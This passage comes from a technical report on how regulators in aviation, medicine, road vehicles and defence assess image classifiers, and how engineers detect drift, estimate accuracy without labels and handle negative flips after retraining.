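The developers call the system "certifiable", but no authority has assessed it, and EASA would prefer tests on mostly real images. The study is more useful for showing where the difficulties are. It shows that engineers can satisfy many DO-178C objectives for a network by careful review and testing, and identifies the few for which they have no direct evidence. It also identifies gaps in EASA's guidance, which, for example, has no objective for checking that the test procedures are correct.

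### Medicine: comparison with an earlier device

The FDA decides on each medical device separately, by one of three routes. Most image-reading software takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. The FDA then writes special controls that later devices of the same type must meet. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

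The FDA's special controls for software that finds and helps diagnose suspicious areas on scans, for example, require the maker to describe the algorithm and test how it performs without a doctor. If doctors will use the software as an aid, the maker must also run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without it. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, for the maker to give a confidence interval for each group. The rules set no minimum accuracy, so the maker proposes one and FDA reviewers judge it against the intended use and earlier devices.

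In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It asks makers to explain how they kept test data independent of training data, to report results for subgroups, and to plan for monitoring the device in use. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve the device and a plan for later changes together.

Public records suggest that much of the evidence behind earlier clearances was thin. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. Makers reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test, for 126 of the devices. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site. Of the 41 devices whose summaries gave the number of test sites, four were tested at one site and eight at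 two. By the rule for held-out hospitals, passing at two randomly chosen hospitals shows only that a device would fail at no more than 78% of all hospitals.

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of 521 authorisations. They counted 148 devices with prospective validation, a much higher share than Wu and colleagues found, but the two groups covered different periods and used their own definitions. Both relied on public documents, so the FDA may have seen tests that they could not count. Hospitals choosing a device also see only what the maker and the FDA publish.

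### Road vehicles: three standards and a safety case

Car makers divide the safety work among three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A camera that fails to detect a pedestrian shows how they fit together:

- **ISO 26262** covers faults. If a memory chip in the camera corrupts the image, engineers deal with it under this standard, which grades the required rigour from A to D according to how severe, how likely and how controllable the danger is.
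- **ISO 21448** covers a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing belongs here. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such failures, set acceptance criteria and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they do not know about.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers the AI component itself, including its data, training and safety analysis. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before a full standard.

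ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most demanding grade. None of the three gives a permitted miss rate for a pedestrian classifier, so the manufacturer has to derive one.

An assurance case organises the resulting evidence. It divides a main claim, such as that a classifier is safe enough for a stated use, into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS method builds the case in six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, the developers write an argument and list the documents that support it. A reviewer can then object to a specific step, for example because the test images do not match the requirement they are supposed to verify.

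Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published a complete example in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. If the network finds a pedestrian, the car brakes unless a separate detector rejects the image as too unlike the training data.

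The requirements for the network follow from those for the car. The car must not hit pedestrians, so the network must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. To account for correlation between frames, another requirement limits how often the network may miss the same pedestrian in successive frames.

The researchers kept the ODD very small and generated all the data in the simulator, so their safety case supports a claim about simulated roads only. It is useful because anyone can inspect it. Car makers rarely publish theirs, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the makers have linked each requirement to a test.

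The standards are also separate from legal approval. In Europe, an authority approves each type of car, and UN Regulation No. 152 requires track tests in which the car approaches a pedestrian dummy. The regulation sets the test speeds and the result the whole car must achieve. A few track runs can reveal that a car does not brake, but they can't show that its miss rate is low in rain, at night or among unfamiliar pedestrians.

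### Defence: tests inform the decision

Suppose a navy wants a drone that recognises types of ship. Developmental testers could use the JATIC tools to degrade recorded images. Operational testing at sea adds opponents, who may repaint a ship or cover its deck. These changes are deliberate, so past images are a poor guide to how often they will occur.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. In December 2024, the department added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

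The guidance is weaker on how to use test results to decide whether to field a system. The directive gives no maximum error rate, number of encounters or confidence level. Each programme sets its own performance thresholds, and independent testers report whether the system is effective and suitable. A separate official then makes the decision, weighing the result against cost and military need, so an urgent need can outweigh a poor test result. Setting the criterion before the test would at least make it clear when a system had been fielded despite failing it.

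When AI replaces an existing system in British military aviation, the UK's Military Aviation Authority tells applicants to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable (MAA, 2025). If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For aircraft that need certification, applicants agree on the details with the authority in a review item. Suggested references for this item include EASA's roadmap.

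If "globally" means on average, a classifier could match a human observer overall and still miss far more vehicles than the observer would in fog. Evaluators can avoid this by requiring the classifier to match the observer in each important condition.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and changes in its surroundings, and protect it against attacks such as adversarial images and tampered training data.

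According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one reason for the postponement. Providers without such a standard have to make their own case that a given error rate is appropriate.

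The Act's high-risk duties apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take those duties into account. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, lists this as the first objective. The Act treats cars similarly, through the rules on type approval. It excludes systems used only for military purposes.

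### How the approaches compare

| Field | Who sets the required performance | What testing under changed conditions | What authorities have approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The applicant, from the safety assessment and in agreement with the authority | Adverse conditions in the ODD, unfamiliar and adversarial images | An FAA issue paper for an altitude adviser at level D |
| Medicine (US) | The maker, subject to FDA review | Results by patient group and imaging equipment | More than 1,000 AI-enabled devices |
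| Road vehicles | The manufacturer for the classifier, UN rules for the whole car | A search for conditions that trigger failures | Complete cars, without a separate approval of the classifier |
| Defence (US) | Each programme | Realistic use against countermeasures | Individual decisions, often unpublished |

In all four fields, the developer or the buyer proposes the classifier's error rate. The authority exerts its influence by rejecting proposals, and outsiders can judge those rejections only where it publishes its reasons.

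Medicine leads in approvals in large part because its classifiers are held to error rates that can be demonstrated with fewer test cases. The IDx-DR trial needed to show a sensitivity of about 85%, which takes a few hundred patients with the disease. The sign reader in the earlier example may miss at most one sign in 2,000, and showing this takes 5,990 encounters without a miss. A doctor also reviews the output of most medical devices, so the FDA can accept error rates that would be far too high for a system that brakes an aircraft.

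None of the four fields requires testing at a fixed number of unseen sites. An applicant in any of them could test a classifier thoroughly at three airports or hospitals and meet its own criterion, but the classifier's performance at a fourth site would be unknown until it was used there.

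## Keeping the evidence valid when the world or the model changes

An approval applies to one fixed version of a classifier in the conditions that engineers tested. Either can change afterwards, for example when an airport repaints its signs, a hospital installs a new scanner, or the developers release a retrained model. Each change makes some of the evidence out of date, and engineers have to work out which parts.

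### Why approvals age

Many changes alter the images a classifier receives. A new scanner may produce sharper edges, an airport may buy a type of baggage tractor that is absent from the training images, and a system approved in summer will later receive its first images of snow. In war the change is often deliberate. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, describes opponents who camouflage their tanks or change how they look to avoid detection.

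People also change their behaviour because the classifier is there. Suppose pilots catch nine in ten of the sign reader's misses in its first month, but only seven in ten once they have come to trust it. Harmful misses triple even though the classifier's miss rate hasn't changed, so no test of the classifier would reveal the problem.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial classifier on three years of stored mammograms from a British regional screening programme (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*). The share of women whom the classifier would have recalled for further examination rose suddenly, roughly tripling, after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. The researchers had to set a separate decision threshold for each version of the equipment's software. Nobody acted on the classifier's outputs,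 but a clinic using it at the time would have had to deal with the extra recalls.

Staff could have noticed this change by counting recalls, without knowing who had cancer. Drift detection applies the same idea to the images.

### Detecting drift in unlabelled images

Drift is a distribution shift that appears after a system enters service. Unlike an OOD detector, which judges one image at a time, a drift detector compares a batch of recent images, called a window, with a reference set from the approved test data. It can therefore detect a change that is too small to make any single image look unusual. A typical detector works like this:

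1. Engineers run the classifier on the reference images and store the feature vector of each one.
2. In use, the system stores the feature vectors of the latest n images.
3. A two-sample test measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. The test calculates how often chance alone would put them this far apart if both came from the same distribution. If the answer is below a limit such as 1%, the system raises an alarm.

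The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one feature at a time. If 30% of reference images have a value below 0.2 on some feature and 55% of recent images do, the gap at that value is 0.25, and the test uses the largest such gap. A ResNet-18 network has 512 features, so engineers need a correction for 512 tests. Alternatively, they can compare whole feature vectors with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

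MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(recent, recent) − 2 × average k(reference, recent)

Here k is a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages roughly cancel. The test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates MMD² each time to estimate how large a value can arise by chance.

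A longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill. In the table's example, the average of one feature shifts by a quarter of its standard deviation, and engineers want a 90% chance of detecting the shift in a full window. The aircraft passes 42 signs per hour, as before.

| False-alarm rate per window | Signs per window | Time to fill the window | Time between false alarms in a fleet of 100 |
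|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 137 | 3.3 hours | 39 minutes |
| 1% | 208 | 5.0 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 306 | 7.3 hours | 73 hours |

The last column gives times in flying hours, assuming all 100 aircraft are in the air. For one aircraft, reducing false alarms fiftyfold only roughly doubles the delay, so a strict limit is usually worth the extra delay.

In practice, an aircraft that spends a day at one snowy airport may fill a window with 200 similar images, which can cause a false alarm. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by comparing each window with reference images from the same season, or by pooling images from the whole fleet.

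Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm. With 130,000 images, the test would detect a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, which probably makes no difference to the miss rate. In the earlier example, the sign reader went over its limit when fog doubled from 3% to 6% of encounters, but that change may barely move the average of most features. Counting foggy encounters directly would have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling from about 550 signs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Engineers should therefore monitor the conditions they already know are dangerous as well as the general features.

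### A comparison of detection tools

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three open-source libraries on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and used two others with matching classes to represent the images the classifiers would see in use. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections, and a vision transformer's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

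Two of the libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, test windows of images, and the researchers tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Longer windows generally improved detection. On ResNet-18 features, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected most shifted windows even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few of that size. The ranking of methods changed with the classifier and the image collection, so developers cannot simply adopt the top one.

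The third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores single images. Its six methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were 83% to 88%, compared with 95% for guessing. These methods are better suited to detecting unfamiliar objects than familiar scenes from a new source, where each image differs only slightly from the training images.

Almansour and Tonguz measured detection as the share of shifted windows that a test flags. A detector that raised an alarm for every window would score 100%, so the result is of little use without the false-alarm rate on unshifted windows. Every image in their shifted windows came from the new collection, whereas real drift often begins with a few images in each window. They paid close attention to computing time, which matters for a small drone, but left out the time needed to collect the images. For the sign reader,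 collecting them takes hours, while the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm shows that the images have changed, not that the classifier makes more errors. Several methods try to estimate the new accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). If the classifier is 96% accurate on a set of labelled images, developers find the confidence threshold that 96% of those images exceed. If 89% of this month's unlabelled images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 89%. Another method, Agreement, measures how often separately trained classifiers give the same answer, because agreement and accuracy often fall together.

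In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy. They call a method effective if the correlation is above 0.7. The table gives results for ATC, Agreement and COTT, a method that compares the predicted classes with the known mix of classes.

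| New images | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

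The best methods ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the methods generally fail on natural shifts is slightly too harsh. But the methods did fail on both medical sets. For women with disease in the X-ray set, COTT tended to rank the worst models highest. The researchers suggest that models can be overconfident about particular groups. A classifier that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong, and a second classifier with the same shortcut will agree with it.

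Two methods passed 0.7 on Camelyon17, but neither is among the four that worked best overall, so a hospital could not have known in advance which method to trust.

As with synthetic corruptions, a high correlation shows only that a method ranks models correctly. A safety engineer has one model and wants to know whether its error rate has passed a limit. So label-free estimates are useful for deciding where to look first, but not for showing that a classifier still meets its criterion.

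### What only new labels can show

However much these methods improve, they cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as eye specialists starting to refer milder cases, because neither the photographs nor the frozen classifier's answers change. In tests by Yu and colleagues, nine of the ten methods worked on NICO++, a set of photographs with changed backgrounds. They suggest this may be because its shift is mostly covariate shift, which changes the photographs themselves.

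Someone therefore has to label a sample of the images collected in use. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and about 580 labels give a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a rise in the sign reader's miss rate from the permitted 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 24,000 labelled encounters. A hundred airliners would collect these in two weeks, but people could hardly label them all by hand. An airport map and the aircraft's recorded position could supply most of the labels automatically.

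Engineers can label fewer images by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 images have low confidence. The engineers label 500 of these and find 100 errors, then label 500 of the other 98,000 and find one. The estimated number of errors is 2,000 × 0.2 + 98,000 × 0.002 = 596, or about 0.6% of all images. A third of that estimate comes from the single error in the second sample, so its uncertainty is large. But a team that labelled only low-confidence images would have missed the errors among the other images, where concept shift often appears.

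Medical follow-up produces labels mainly for the patients a retinal classifier refers. They see a specialist, which reveals false alarms, but patients it clears go home, so missed cases can go unnoticed. At the disease rate and accuracy of the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of cleared patients have the disease, so finding 30 of them would require examining about 700 cleared patients. Without such a sample, the maker's checks after sale (post-market monitoring) can miss a fall in sensitivity for years. The examiners should not see the classifier's result, because it may influence their diagnosis.

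In aviation, images could come from the recorder. The second issue of EASA's concept paper includes data recording for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask how applicants will detect degradation and data drift after deployment, but it does not propose a detection delay or a sample size.

### Retraining and negative flips

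When monitoring shows that performance has fallen, developers usually add the new images to the training data and retrain. The new model may be more accurate overall and still fail on images that the old one got right. The negative flip rate measures this:

negative flip rate = (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all test images)

The positive flip rate counts the opposite changes, from wrong to right. The new accuracy equals the old accuracy minus the negative flip rate plus the positive flip rate, so two models with the same accuracy can differ on no images or on many. If a ResNet-50 with a 23.9% error rate on ImageNet replaces a ResNet-18 with a 30.2% error rate, those two error rates alone are consistent with any negative flip rate from zero to 23.9%.

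The original test set can miss most of the negative flips. Suppose a developer replaced the best of the tied Camelyon17 networks with the worst. Both score 95% at the training hospitals, so the negative flip rate there would be at most 5%. At the new hospital, where accuracy would fall from 95% to about 50%, the rate would be at least about 45%.

Negative flips also weaken the other barriers. Crews may know that the old sign reader fails at one stand and take extra care there. If the new version reads that sign correctly but misses one elsewhere, the miss rate stays the same, but crews don't know to take extra care at the new location.

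To compare two versions, evaluators run both on the same encounters and look only at those where exactly one is wrong. Suppose the new version misclassifies nine signs that the old version got right, and correctly classifies four that the old version got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur 13% of the time, so the result does not prove that the new version is worse. Each of the nine errors still deserves an engineer's attention, particularly if most were in fog.

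Regression testing means checking that a change has not broken something that used to work. For ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and repeat only those tests. Retraining can change every weight, so they can't limit the tests in this way. A change of camera affects the evidence differently:

| Evidence | New weights, same camera | Same weights, new camera |
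|---|---|---|
| Hazards and acceptance criterion | Keep, if the use is the same | Check whether the ODD still fits |
| Test images | Keep only those that nobody used in retraining | Collect new ones |
| Miss rates in each condition and at outside sites | Measure again | Measure again |
| Fog, blur and noise sweeps | Repeat | Repeat with the new sensor's properties |
| Proofs of local robustness | Repeat | Still true, but for images from the old camera |
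| Decision threshold, calibration and OOD monitor | Refit and test | Refit and test |
| Errors shared with a backup network | Count again | Count again |
| Checks on the aircraft's computer | Repeat | Repeat if image processing has changed |

Developers can save some labelling by running the new version alongside the old one, without acting on its output, and labelling only the encounters where the two disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 10,000 encounters, 100 labels are enough to calculate exactly how much better or worse the new version did across all 10,000. This does not replace the acceptance test, because it does not reveal cases where both versions make the same error.

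### Two regulators' rules on change

The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers models that are frozen at the time of approval and excludes "online learning processes", in which a model keeps learning in operation. The exclusion is not an explicit ban, but an applicant whose classifier learned in flight would have no objectives to follow. Developers can still retrain on the ground, freeze the result and seek approval for the change.

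In the US, a maker can get some future changes approved in advance, as described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, under any of the three approval routes. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to FDA slides, the plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

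According to FDA Law Blog (2025), the FDA recommends only a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough for the maker to verify and validate. The plan should state whether each change will be made automatically or by hand, when it will happen, how many of the installed devices will receive it, and whether users have to do anything. The FDA's guidance differs from the European guidance in mentioning automatic changes.

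A plan for a retinal classifier that needs to work with a second camera might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Description.** The maker will retrain the classifier once with images from camera B. The disease, the patients and the output stay the same, and only clinics with camera B will receive the update.
- **Protocol.** Before training, the maker sets aside patients whom staff have photographed with camera B. The lower confidence limit must exceed 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. If the new version fails, the maker does not release it.
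- **Impact.** More clinics can offer screening, but the new version may miss cases that the old one caught. The maker will examine every negative flip and keep the old version available.

If a classifier's true sensitivity is 90%, the protocol needs about 360 diseased patients to give it an 80% chance of passing the sensitivity limit. That means testing about 1,500 patients if 24% have the disease. Under the plan, the maker must still run this test but doesn't need to make a new submission. Detecting a different eye disease would change the device's purpose, so the plan would not cover it. The FDA guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

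Neither position has changed much. The FDA published a draft in April 2023, guidance in December 2024 that widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, and then the August 2025 version. EASA's announcement of the proposed third issue does not mention learning in operation. The issue adds reinforcement learning, which differs from learning in operation because developers can do it in a simulator and freeze the system before approval.

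### Restricting the ODD or updating the model

When conditions change, an operator can keep the approved classifier and stop using it in the new conditions, or the developers can update it.

Restricting the ODD is quick and does not change the model's weights, so the existing evidence still holds for the conditions that remain. If one airport installs signs in a new style, the airline can switch off the sign reader there the same day. However, crews lose the system where they may need it most, and the fallback has to handle every encounter with the excluded conditions. Someone must also notice the change and describe it in terms the system can check. Restriction would not help if every airport changed its signs at once.

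Moore argues for frequent updates because nobody can list battlefield conditions in advance, and a classifier restricted to permitted conditions might soon have none left. He proposes that soldiers continuously measure the model's uncertainty, collect and label images where it is high, fine-tune the model on them and redeploy it. This is a concept paper without measurements on images. Its method for measuring uncertainty comes from a study of river flow, where the output is a number, and Moore does not explain how to apply it to class labels. Selecting images by high uncertainty would also miss a camouflaged tank that the model confidently classifies as a truck.

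The main objection to updating a strict classifier often is that each version needs a long test and could pass it by chance. If the sign reader's developers released a version every month, each version would need 5,990 new encounters with holding-position signs and no misses, which adds up to about 36,000 flight hours a year. A version with a miss rate exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing. If twelve versions in a row were slightly worse than the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is 46%.

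A medical device with a looser limit can support more updates, because each test needs far fewer cases. For the sign reader, it makes more sense to switch it off immediately in the new conditions, have the crew read the signs while it collects images there, and release one thoroughly tested update when it has enough images. A military unit facing new camouflage every week may not be able to wait. If it updates without time for a full test, its commanders should treat the new version as untested and have a person confirm its output.
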